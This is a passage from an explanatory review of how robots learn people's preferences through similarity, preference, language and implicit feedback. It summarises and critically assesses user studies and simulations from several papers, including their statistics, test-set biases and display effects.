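Ten people aged 20 to 28 from a university campus took part. Most had a technical background, and the researchers caution that the results apply to that population and not to users in general. The researchers explained the two features (height and distance from the laptop) beforehand. They also removed a human figure from the simulated scene so that nobody would judge movements by their distance from it. Participants could turn the scene, replay each movement and see its path drawn as a line.

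Each person gave 100 similarity answers and then 100 preference answers for an assigned scenario, after practising each kind of query. Six of the ten scenarios involved both features, and the other four involved only one. For example, one scenario with both features combined smoke in the kitchen (stay high) with an empty mug (stay close to the laptop).

Bobu and colleagues trained one embedding on everyone's similarity answers. Using this embedding, they trained each person's reward network on 70% of the preference answers and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 50 different splits so that the result wouldn't depend on a lucky split. They also ran two variations. In one, they trained the embedding on nine people's similarity answers and tested it on the preferences of the tenth, leaving out each person in turn. In the other, they replaced the preference answers with simulated ones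 to see how much human noise worsened the results.

| Measure | Similarity embedding compared with random embedding | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature prediction error | About half | < 0.0001 |
| Preference accuracy | Higher | 0.025 |
| Preference accuracy, person left out of embedding training | Higher | 0.043 |
| Preference accuracy, simulated preference answers | Higher | < 0.001 |

The drop in feature prediction error is the clearest result. Height and distance from the laptop were much easier to predict from the similarity embedding, so people's answers to the similarity queries contained information about both. The gain in preference accuracy was smaller than in simulation, and the evidence for it is weaker, especially because the degrees of freedom in these tests are calculated as if there were twenty people instead of ten. Accuracy was almost the same for people whose answers weren't used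 to train the embedding. If that holds up, a new user could skip the similarity queries and benefit from other people's answers, although everyone in this study had heard the same explanation of the same two features.

The similarity embedding used 1,000 human answers, while the baseline, a random embedding, used none. The study therefore shows that similarity answers from real people are useful, but not that they are a better use of people's time than another 100 preference queries each. Only the simulations compared similarity and preference queries on equal terms.

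Three trajectories from the mug example show why some participants struggled to trade off the two features:

- A is 1 dm above the table and 4 dm from the laptop.
- B is 3 dm above the table and 3 dm from the laptop.
- D is 1 dm above the table and 2.5 dm from the laptop.

A and D have the same height, while B and D are nearly the same distance from the laptop. If both features count equally, the squared differences add up to 2.25 for A and D, 4.25 for B and D, and 5 for A and B, so A and D are the most alike. But if a squared difference in height counts less than half as much as one in distance from the laptop, B and D are the most alike.

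So a person has to decide how much each feature counts, and would naturally decide by what they care about at the moment. The cook in the steamy kitchen, who watches the mug's height, would pair A and D, while someone worried only about the laptop would pair B and D. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity queries may not be entirely independent of preference. They suggest basing later queries on a first estimate of the important features, so that fewer features change at once. They also noticed that people took much longer on some triplets than on others, and propose using the response time to judge how far to trust an answer.

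### Learning from what people choose to try

Similarity queries are tedious even when they work. People with a new robot want to set it up, and answering 100 questions about which movements look alike doesn't visibly get them closer to that. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) looked for a way to get the same kind of data from something people would do anyway.

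Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled home robot that was helping to find lost items. Each participant designed four signals, including "I am searching" and "I have your item", and each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. Participants chose from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, browsing up to 100 options at a time and trying the ones that looked interesting on the robot.

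The researchers labelled every option a person tried "explored" and the rest "ignored". They built triplets from two options of one kind and one of the other, and trained an embedding with the same two-term triplet loss that SIRL uses. If someone is offered four sounds and tries only the second and fourth, those two count as alike, and so do the first and third.

This produces a lot of data with little effort from the user. Someone who tries 5 options out of 100 generates 23,275 possible triplets without answering any questions. People took about 9 seconds per option they tried, compared with 27 seconds to choose a favourite from three options in a separate query interface. But 22,325 of those triplets pair two ignored options, and a person may ignore one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too quiet. The method relies on such misleading pairings averaging out over many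 searches and people.

To test this, Dennler and colleagues recruited 42 new people, who each ranked sets of five behaviours in ten rounds. They trained rewards on 70% of each person's rankings and measured how well those rewards predicted the rest. For videos and sounds, the most accurate embedding combined the exploration data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a behaviour and reconstruct it. For head movements, the same combination tied with exploration data alone and with a random network.

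The researchers also tested how quickly a simple weighted sum could recover someone's favourite, for three types of behaviour and five sizes of embedding. An embedding that used exploration data came first in 13 of these 15 tests. Three of the seven methods used such data, so by chance they would have come first in six or seven. This is good evidence that people's browsing contains information about what they care about. However, exploration data without an autoencoder came first only once. For sounds, it did worse at three of the five sizes than a variational autoencoder, which also standardises the distribution of the numbers it produces. Exploration data seems to work best as an addition to other training.

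No embedding in the study came from similarity queries, so nobody yet knows whether browsing is a good substitute for them. One advantage of browsing is that the researchers didn't need to tell anyone which features to attend to. But it depends on curiosity, and Dennler and colleagues expect people who already know a robot well to explore less. It also requires summaries that people can take in at a glance, which are harder to make for an arm's movements than for short videos.

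### Asking about one feature at a time

Other recent work returns to asking about named features. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), published in 2026 as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, starts from the observation that a feature's importance depends on the situation. For example, distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly at all when it is off. The robot shows a person two snapshots of a scene and asks in which one it better respects a single named feature, given the context. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which is a similarity judgement about one feature. If someone says that 2 cm and 50 cm from a cold stove are equally fine, the robot learns that distance is irrelevant when the stove is cold.

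A small network learns a "calibrated" feature from these answers. The network takes the ordinary distance and the state of the scene, and returns an adjusted value that can be the same everywhere when the stove is cold. Because the question covers only one feature, people don't have to weigh height against distance. But the researchers must know the features in advance, a requirement that similarity queries were meant to avoid.

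In simulation, this helped most when data were scarce. In one task where only the stove's effect depended on context, accuracy after five preference queries was 80% with the calibrated feature and 65% with the best alternative, which had learned its representation from preferences on many tasks. When context affected all three features, the advantage after five queries fell to 4 to 9 percentage points.

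In the user study, 12 people aged 22 to 65 taught their own preferences for how far a robot should stay from a person when carrying sharp or blunt utensils, and from a stove at different temperatures. They wrote down what they wanted, then answered 100 queries per feature, which takes 8 to 10 minutes. There was no known right answer to check the learned features against, so participants inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature, trained on 0, 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, then rated and ranked them.

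| Answers used for training | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (4 to 28) | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Ratings rose significantly up to 50 answers and then levelled off, so about five minutes per feature may be enough. Participants compared only versions of the same method, so the study shows that people can answer these questions, but not that the questions work better than others. The study could also have checked how well the first 50 answers predicted the next 50.

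For the distance from a person, six of the 12 participants wrote down the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay farther away. The other six gave five different versions. One wanted a safety zone that no utensil should enter, and another didn't care where the spoon and spatula went. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues conclude that a general preference learned from many people can be a starting point, but that robots will still need to adapt to each person. The same worry applies to an embedding pooled from several people's similarity answers, because people can agree that distance matters and still disagree about which distances are effectively the same.

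The robot can also work out which feature to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the fact that people who attend to a feature tend to keep it consistent across demonstrations. If the distance from the laptop varies widely, the person either doesn't care about it or forgot about it while keeping the mug upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it says it is unsure about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

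Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their extra demonstrations raised normalised reward by 0.021 on average. Reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small on a scale of about 0 to 1. It arose partly because the learning program gave extra weight to the named feature, which was justified only when the robot had asked people to attend to that feature. The robot also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it, so the study tested the effect of explaining the feature and not the robot's ability to detect it.

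*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further by letting people correct the robot's list of features in their own words. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove one that no longer seems relevant, such as distance from a bowl. Twelve people used this system, called FLEX, and two simpler ones, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them. They gave each system five corrections, trying to get the robot to make a movement the researchers had chosen.

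Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives on understanding their intent (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031). Its task performance was also significantly better than that of the system that could only add features (p = 0.035), but it was not significantly easier to use than either alternative. Each participant used each system on a different task, paired at random, so differences between the tasks added noise to these comparisons.

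A sentence conveys in seconds what might take dozens of similarity queries, but the language model uses common sense to fill in what the sentence leaves out. Its developers say this works for widely shared preferences and fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The preferences in their study were all widely shared, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. One participant in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study wanted the robot's hand to stay farther from the stove the hotter the stove was, except when the hand was holding a spatula.

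## Asking which behaviour is better

After a robot has learned that people notice the height of a mug, it still has to learn whether a particular person wants the mug high or low. Researchers usually use preference queries for this. They first have to decide how many options to show, whether to allow ties, how long each movement should last, and which questions to ask and how many.

### Pairs, rankings, ties and clips

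A person can rank three trajectories in six ways, so a ranking carries up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two. The person has to watch only one more movement. The learning program usually treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. In the mug example, the owner of the favourite mug scores trajectories A, B and C at 1.75, 0.75 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, extended to three options, the owner picks A first with probability 0.65 and then B over C with probability 0.68, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.65 × 0.68, or 0.44.

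Longer rankings carry even more information, but people have to remember all the movements while they sort them. Dennler and colleagues showed three at a time because working memory is limited. They also added a "Favorite" box because people in a pilot study wanted to return to movements they had seen earlier.

Watching the robot also takes time. In that study, a robot arm took nine seconds to hand over an object, so a set of three handovers took 27 seconds to watch. Someone who taught the robot for five minutes could rank at most 11 sets, even without stopping to think.

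Researchers can ask more questions in the same time by cutting trajectories into short clips, but people may judge a clip by what seems about to happen. If someone prefers a clip because the arm looks ready to turn away from a laptop, the learning program will attribute the preference to the positions in the clip, not to the turn the person expected. Showing whole trajectories avoids this problem and is practical when a movement lasts only a few seconds.

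A forced choice causes a different problem when a person has no preference. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its user being the owner of the favourite mug, the cook in the steamy kitchen or the espresso drinker, and asks whether A or B is better. The user is the espresso drinker, who likes both equally and picks A at random. The probability of "owner" rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and the probability of "espresso drinker" falls to 0.32. If the espresso drinker had picked B, the probability of "espresso drinker" would have risen only to 0.35. An "about equal" option would let this person state their indifference directly, which the robot could otherwise learn only from many inconsistent choices.

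People also find it easier to answer when they can say they are unsure, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, which cites *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) for the finding. But people may use the option to avoid hard choices, and they differ in what they consider "about equal". Researchers who offer the option also have to decide beforehand how to count ties when calculating accuracy.

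### Updating beliefs after each answer

Suppose the robot is considering two equally likely lists of weights. The first belongs to the owner, who favours A over B by 1 and so picks A with probability 0.73. The second belongs to someone who only wants the mug high, with a weight of 0.5 on height and 0 on distance from the laptop. This person favours B by 1 and picks A with probability 0.27.

If the person picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first list from 0.5 to 0.73. Suppose the next query shows a different pair with the same differences in height and distance, and the person again picks the option that is more likely under the first list. The probability rises to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 0.88. The opposite answer would have returned it to 0.5. One surprising answer therefore doesn't rule out either list, which is useful because people make mistakes.

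The second query needs to show a different pair because people remember their answers. Someone who sees A and B again will probably repeat the first answer to be consistent, and the program will count the repeat as new evidence.

### Choosing the next question

Some queries would teach the robot much more than others. The standard way to compare them is by information gain, which *Asking Easy Questions* expresses as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

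information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

Both terms are entropies. When one of two possible answers has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. To get the first term, the program averages the predictions of all the candidate weight lists and calculates the entropy of that average. To get the second, it calculates the entropy of each candidate's prediction and averages the results.

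In the example, the two candidates give A probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The average is 0.5, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Under either candidate alone, the answer has an entropy of 0.84 bits, so the query is expected to provide 0.16 bits of information. The table compares it with three other queries.

| Query | First candidate picks A | Second candidate picks A | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
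|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates disagree mildly | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Candidates disagree strongly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Both strongly favour A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Both are indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third query is very easy to answer but useless, because both candidates lead to the same answer. The fourth is equally useless and also annoying. The best query has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person knows immediately.

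An older rule, volume removal, picks the query whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the robot's beliefs. A query's score depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. The first, second and fourth queries in the table therefore all get the maximum score of 0.5, and a program using this rule could ask someone to compare a trajectory with itself. The mini-golf paper proves that this can't happen under its information-gain rule, which gives a query with two identical options the lowest possible score.

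Computing information gain can be slow. In Dennler and colleagues' simulations, choosing one query took 0.4 seconds with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32. This matters because people dislike waiting, as the participants who waited 45 seconds for each query showed.

Tung and colleagues asked six questions per task for each method, Merker and colleagues asked ten, and the mini-golf study used 15 per method. Six two-way choices can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, but four weights with five possible levels each have 625 combinations. Six questions were still enough for a median reward correlation of 0.97 on Tung and colleagues' tabletop task, presumably because a rough estimate of the weights can rank most movements correctly.

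More complicated reward functions need far more queries. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many queries a simulated user must answer before the learned reward's error on test comparisons falls to 10%. The estimates were 958 queries when chosen at random, 563 when chosen by information gain, and 413 when chosen by the paper's own rule, Boundary Lookahead. Noisier answers raised all three numbers but also increased the benefit of choosing queries carefully. Even 413 is over 20 times the number of queries most people answer in a laboratory session, so a method that needs a flexible reward function may perform well in simulation but be impractical with people.

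### Why the test needs its own questions

When a robot chooses its own questions, researchers can't test it simply by holding out some of the answers. The robot picks questions whose answers are hard to predict, so they are not a representative sample of the comparisons it will face.

Suppose a learned reward predicts a person's answers with 95% accuracy on four-fifths of all pairs and 55% on the rest. Its accuracy is 87% on randomly drawn pairs, but 55% if the test contains only the pairs the robot was unsure about. A second robot with the same reward would score 87% if it had asked its questions at random and was tested on some of those questions. The researchers might wrongly conclude that choosing questions carefully had made the learning worse.

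The bias can also go the other way, because some selection rules produce questions that people find easy. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, compared ordinary preference queries with queries that also ask which feature mattered most. In a small pilot study, they estimated how consistently people chose between trajectories by fitting the number that multiplies the rewards in the Bradley-Terry rule. This number was 1.6 for ordinary queries and 5.65 for queries that also asked about features. If two rewards differ by 0.5, a person picks the better option 69% of the time when the number is 1.6 and 94% of the time when it is 5.65. The researchers suggest that the difference is partly because their program chose pairs that differed in only a few features. Testing on held-out answers to such pairs would make almost any learned reward look more accurate.

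The remedy is to test every method on the same separate set of randomly drawn questions. However, when researchers generate movements by choosing a robot's actions at random, most of the results are dull. A simulated car shuffles back and forth, and a robot that should hit a falling capsule misses it. A test drawn from these movements mostly measures whether the robot can rank dull behaviour, and it favours a robot trained on equally dull random questions.

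For their simulations, the mini-golf researchers therefore kept only test trajectories whose features differed by at least a set distance. They warn that with too many test trajectories, random questions can seem to work as well as chosen ones, or better. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* balances its test set by the size of the gap between the two rewards, so that easy comparisons don't heavily outnumber hard ones. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things, so an accuracy score means little without a description of the test set.

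### Two yardsticks in the mini-golf study

The mini-golf study is an early example of a user study with both a separate test and a rating of the final behaviour. Its method models the reward with a Gaussian process, which requires only the assumption that similar shots get similar rewards, not a formula for the reward. For every combination of speed and angle, the Gaussian process gives an estimated reward and its uncertainty, and the program uses both to calculate information gain.

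Participants answered the questions for all three methods and the test in shuffled order, so that tiredness or practice would affect each set about equally. The robot then played the best shot according to each of the three learned rewards, again in shuffled order, and participants rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Measure (average) | Gaussian process, chosen questions | Weighted sum, chosen questions | Gaussian process, random questions |
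|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Rating of final shot | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The proposed method did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). Each alternative changes only one part of the method, so the weighted sum shows the effect of a less flexible reward function, and the random questions show the effect of not choosing questions carefully. The two changes lowered accuracy equally, but on the shots the weighted sum scored 3.5 points lower than the proposed method and the random questions scored 1.8 points lower.

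However, the task suited the proposed method because it had only two features and people could prefer a target in the middle, a preference that a weighted sum can't represent. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Gaussian processes also become slow with many features. The study is good evidence that chosen questions help and that a weighted sum can be too simple, but it doesn't show that a Gaussian process is the better choice for most robots.

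### Questions that show progress

A robot that chooses its questions by information gain tends to show people mediocre movements, as described earlier. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured this with simulated users in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*. With eight features, choosing questions by information gain produced weights whose alignment with the true ones averaged 0.85 over 30 rankings, slightly better than the two alternatives. But the movements shown had an average true reward of −0.001, on a scale where 1 is best.

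One alternative, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), searches for good movements directly. It draws options from a cloud of points in the space of features, then moves the cloud towards the ones the person ranked highly and stretches it in promising directions. The options improve, but they come from a smaller and smaller region and can be hard to tell apart. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG (IG stands for information gain), draws many points from the same cloud, sorts them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and shows a movement from the centre of each cluster. The options should therefore be both good and visibly different. With eight simulated features, the average reward of the options was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for plain CMA-ES.

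Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then tried all three methods. They taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to make happy, sad and angry gestures. After five minutes with a method, they rated four statements about ease of use, such as "I find the robot easy to teach", and four about whether the robot had changed because of them. After each set of three tasks, they ranked the methods. *Improving through Interaction*, the 2026 paper, describes the same participants and user-study results, so it is not a replication.

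| Measure (average) | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapted to me (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Ranking (2 is best, 0 is worst) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly higher than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.022) and information gain (p = 0.009). They also felt it adapted more than either, and found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES. It wasn't significantly easier to use than information gain, which also shows clearly different options. These results fit the explanation that distinct options make ranking easy and improving options make teaching feel worthwhile.

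These measures describe the experience of teaching, though, and a robot can seem to adapt simply because it shows better movements. The researchers didn't have participants compare the final handovers or gestures. In the 2026 simulations, information gain learned more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when there were few features. With four features, its alignment was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. The embeddings in the user study had only four and six dimensions, so people may have preferred a method that learned their preferences slightly less accurately. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG both learned more accurately and showed better movements.

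The paper also tested the methods on four simulated robot tasks, each with four features, and concludes that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse than the others. Its own averages don't support this for every task. When simulated users chose a robot's voice, alignment was 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain. The lower alignment may be acceptable if people would otherwise give up before the robot had learned anything, but a study would have to measure both the users' experience and the robot's final behaviour to show this.

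### Adding a reason to the choice

Asking people why they chose as they did is another way to get more information from each query. Basu and colleagues did this with a simulated car whose driving was described by seven features, including speed and distance from other cars. After picking one of two trajectories, each person named the feature that mattered most.

The program assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by how much the two trajectories differ on it. In the mug example, the owner has no clear answer for A and B because height and distance both contribute 0.5. Height has a weight of 0.25, ignoring its sign, and differs by 2 dm, while distance has a weight of 0.5 and differs by 1 dm. Basu and colleagues allowed people to answer "I don't know" in such cases. In simulation, this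 raised the probability the robot assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the program also took likely skips into account while choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected a more realistic model of the user to help, and suspected that it interacted badly with volume removal, their rule for choosing questions.

Ten students with driving experience each answered 20 queries of each kind. Each student then compared trajectories that the two learned rewards produced in ten new environments. Students preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on all four statements about the car's behaviour, including whether they would like to ride in the car. Comparing behaviour in new environments is a strong test because it doesn't depend on a reference reward or on questions that either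 method selected. The main limitation of asking for reasons is that the robot's features must have names that people understand, so the method doesn't work with an ordinary learned embedding.

### Replacing the choice with a sentence

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows a single trajectory. Instead of choosing between behaviours, the person types how the trajectory should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

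To interpret such sentences, the researchers first trained an embedding that represents both movements and language. They trained it on pairs of trajectories, with sentences describing how the second differed from the first. Training aligned the step from the first trajectory to the second with the direction of the sentence in the embedding. For example, if a movement is at (0.2, 0.5) in a two-number embedding and "move faster" is the step (1, 0), the improved movement should be at (1.2, 0.5), even if the robot has no recorded movement there.

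The program then infers from each sentence that the person prefers the imagined improvement to the movement they saw, and probably also to other improvements they could have asked for instead. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove could have asked for more speed, so distance presumably matters more to them at that moment. The program feeds both preferences into the Bradley-Terry rule as if the person had made a series of choices.

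Ten people taught a real arm to pick up a spoon near a pan, once with 20 sentences and once with 20 choices between two movements. After every five queries, they watched the movement that the robot currently ranked first and rated it from 1 to 5. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with language (p < 0.05). People also took 11.3% less time per query on average, even though they had to type, because they watched one movement instead of two and didn't have to agonise over near ties. In the final survey they judged the two methods as follows:

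| People satisfied, out of 10 | Language | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 9 | 1 |
| Convenient | 6 | 8 |
| Adaptable | 8 | 3 |

Choosing was slower, but two more of the ten people called it convenient, presumably because clicking takes less thought than composing a sentence. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The comparison probably makes language look somewhat better than it is. The pairs were random, so people faced near ties that choosing pairs by information gain would have avoided. The same ten people had also just finished another study in which they corrected the robot's movements with language, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced them. The training sentences covered only speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. The researchers say they still need to solve the problems of objects missing from the training data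 and vague requests such as "Be careful around that stove".

Hirota and colleagues ran a further study to test whether using information gain to choose which movement to show would improve the language method. This had clearly helped in simulation. In the user study, ten people gave slightly higher survey scores to the version that used information gain, but the ratings of the robot's behaviour did not differ significantly (p < 0.33). The study drew its 20 queries from only 32 trajectories, so even a random selection would have covered much of the pool. A user study of a selection rule needs a pool large enough for the rule to make a difference.

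### Learning from what people do

When a person and a robot work together, the robot can also learn from what the person does. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 21 people make pizzas with a robot arm that passed them the ingredients. Each person chose a preference from a list, such as which ingredient should go on first or how many ingredients could be on the shared workspace at once. This gave people some choice while still letting the researchers know which preference the robot should learn.

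Participants could give explicit feedback by pressing one of two buttons to say whether the robot's action was acceptable. Their own actions provided implicit feedback, which is evidence people give without intending to teach. If the cheese and the sauce are both within reach and someone adds the cheese, the program treats this as a choice of cheese over every other action possible at that moment. It then does the same calculation as for an answer to a preference query. This assumes that the weights behind the person's own actions also describe what they want from the robot.

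This evidence is appealing because people produce it simply by doing the task, but the robot can't count on each action being informative. If the robot has passed a person only the cheese, it learns little about their preferred order when they add it, for the same reason that it learns nothing from a query that both candidates would answer the same way.

The researchers used a practice pizza to estimate how consistent each person's actions and button presses were, then learned the weights from three more pizzas. They measured the distance between the learned and reference weights, and how often a robot acting on the learned weights would not take the best action.

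| Measure (average, lower is better) | Buttons only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in weights | 1.005 | 0.911 | 0.849 |
| Share of conflicting robot actions | 0.466 | 0.333 | 0.364 |

Using both buttons and actions as feedback gave the lowest error in the weights, but the overall difference between the three conditions was not significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Actions alone led to the fewest conflicts, although the gap between that condition and the combined one is well within the uncertainty. The buttons seem to have added little to what the robot could learn by watching.

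In simulation, combining actions and buttons had been clearly better, with an average error of 0.15 after ten pizzas, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. But the simulated people gave correct feedback on every robot action. Real people sometimes forget to press the buttons, and the researchers had a second robot remind them from time to time.

The study also can't show whether people would enjoy working with a robot that learns this way. The program learned afterwards from recorded data, so no participant saw the robot follow the inferred preference.

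## How display and instructions change the answers

A robot that learns from people's answers treats each answer as evidence of what the person values. But people can judge only what they notice on the display, and their judgment depends on how they interpret the question. If someone doesn't see that the robot's arm knocked over a cup, or reads "better" as "faster", the robot will learn a preference the person doesn't have.

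### The same movements in virtual reality and on a screen

The camera angle alone can change what people understand, as it did for some of Bobu and colleagues' participants when they judged similarity. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, showed 102 people the first half of two reaching movements by a simulated arm and asked which of four coloured cubes the arm would pick up. Each person saw the movements from one of three angles, and the angle affected how often people guessed correctly.

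*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the display also changes preferences. Thirty-one people judged how a small wheeled robot should drive past boxes and a standing person. Each answered the same 25 preference queries in three displays, for a total of 2,325 answers: a virtual reality (VR) headset, a video from the standing person's viewpoint, and a video from above. Each query compared two movements with the same start and goal. Participants watched one after the other and could not replay them. The researchers shuffled the order of the displays and of the queries within each display.

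For every pair of displays the researchers compared, people gave the same answer in both between 67% and 69% of the time. Random answers would have matched 50% of the time. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between displays, but the study has no figure for how often people would give the same answer if they saw a query twice in the same display, which is needed to support this conclusion. Suppose a person has one fixed preference for each query but gives the opposite answer 19% of the time, through doubt or inattention. Their answers in two displays would match with probability 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%, even if the display made no difference.

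The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because random slips would not favour one kind of path. When people changed their answer between VR and a screen, they tended to pick a shorter, straighter path on the screen, and sometimes one that passed closer to the standing person. However, the researchers did not test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the two movements in a query differed.

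People felt more confident in their answers with VR than with either video and found it more fun. About 91% ranked it first as the display they would want to use, though they did not rank it significantly easier to use. Their greater confidence is not evidence that their answers were more reliable. If VR answers contained fewer slips, they should match the answers from each video more often than the answers from the two videos match each other. They did, but only by about two percentage points, which is much smaller than the variation between people.

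For each display, the researchers then trained one reward function on everyone's answers and used it to train a policy, the program that decides how the robot drives. The learned reward made up a fifth of the policy's training objective, and the basic driving task made up the rest. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Measure | VR | Video from above | First-person video | No preferences |
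|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person (m) | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Path length (m) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Travel time (s) | 9.6 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Runs with a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

The policy trained on VR answers kept 13 cm farther from the person than the one trained on videos from above, which fits the pattern in the disagreements. But with only one policy per display, some of these differences could come from chance variation in training, even between policies trained on the same answers. No participant judged the resulting behaviour, so the study doesn't show which display led to the behaviour people wanted. Its advice to keep the display the same throughout a study is still sound.

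### What people miss when they compare movements

A better view helps only if people know what to look for. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first studied how people compare robot movements. Twelve people each watched 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picked up a can and dropped it in a bin, and chose the better video in each pair. They then watched a recording of their screen and explained what they had been thinking.

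All twelve participants put either safety or efficiency first. They judged safety by collisions and distances, and efficiency by speed, time and path length. Many also mentioned how smoothly the arm moved or how it gripped the can.

The interviews revealed three difficulties. First, people's standards shifted as they learned what the robot could do. One participant objected to knocked-over cans until he saw the robot pick one up, after which he cared less about collisions. His early and late answers followed different rules, but fitting a single set of weights to them treats the rule as constant. Second, people missed details, such as a small collision between the can and the table, and a video can't show how hard the gripper squeezes or how much power the arm uses. Third, they struggled to stay focused. One called the task "incredibly tedious", even though the longest session lasted only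 22 minutes.

FARPLS, the system Lyu and colleagues built, has an aid for each difficulty:

- It begins with very different movements, so that people see the range before they settle on their standards.
- It has buttons that replay key moments, such as a collision or the can's highest point, and charts that show the feature on which each movement is most unusual.
- It repeats an earlier pair after about every ten new ones. People who give the same answer see a message of praise, and people who don't see a suggestion to take a break.

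In a test with 42 new participants, half used FARPLS and the other half saw only the videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| Measure (average) | Videos only | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Time spent answering (s) | 1,350 | 1,877 | 0.002 |
| Easy to establish criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.025 |
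| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |

People using FARPLS were more consistent but took 39% longer. The three smallest p-values come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. This would hardly affect the consistency result, but the p-value for the paper's claim that FARPLS made the task less boring would rise from 0.042 to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

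In the group without aids, 18 of 21 people had not considered power use, 14 had not considered contact force, and 8 had not considered the can's orientation. Yet this group was not significantly less confident than the FARPLS group, so confidence ratings are a poor substitute for checking what people noticed.

FARPLS may have made people's answers more consistent by helping them work out what they cared about. But a chart that highlights the same unusual feature each time a pair appears also gives people the same reason to choose, whether or not they cared about that feature before. One participant said he turned to features such as power use when his main criteria didn't separate the movements. The FARPLS group also learned from the messages that someone was checking their consistency, which could have encouraged them to remember their answers. The study can't separate these explanations,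 because it tested all the aids together and didn't train a reward function on the answers. The greater consistency therefore doesn't show that FARPLS captured people's preferences better. To test that, the study could have trained a robot on each group's answers and asked people which robot behaved better.

The 79% figure means that people contradicted themselves on about a fifth of repeated pairs even when the display stayed the same. Ordinary inconsistency could plausibly account for much of the disagreement between displays in the VR study too, but the tasks were different, so subtracting one figure from the other would be too simple.

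### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

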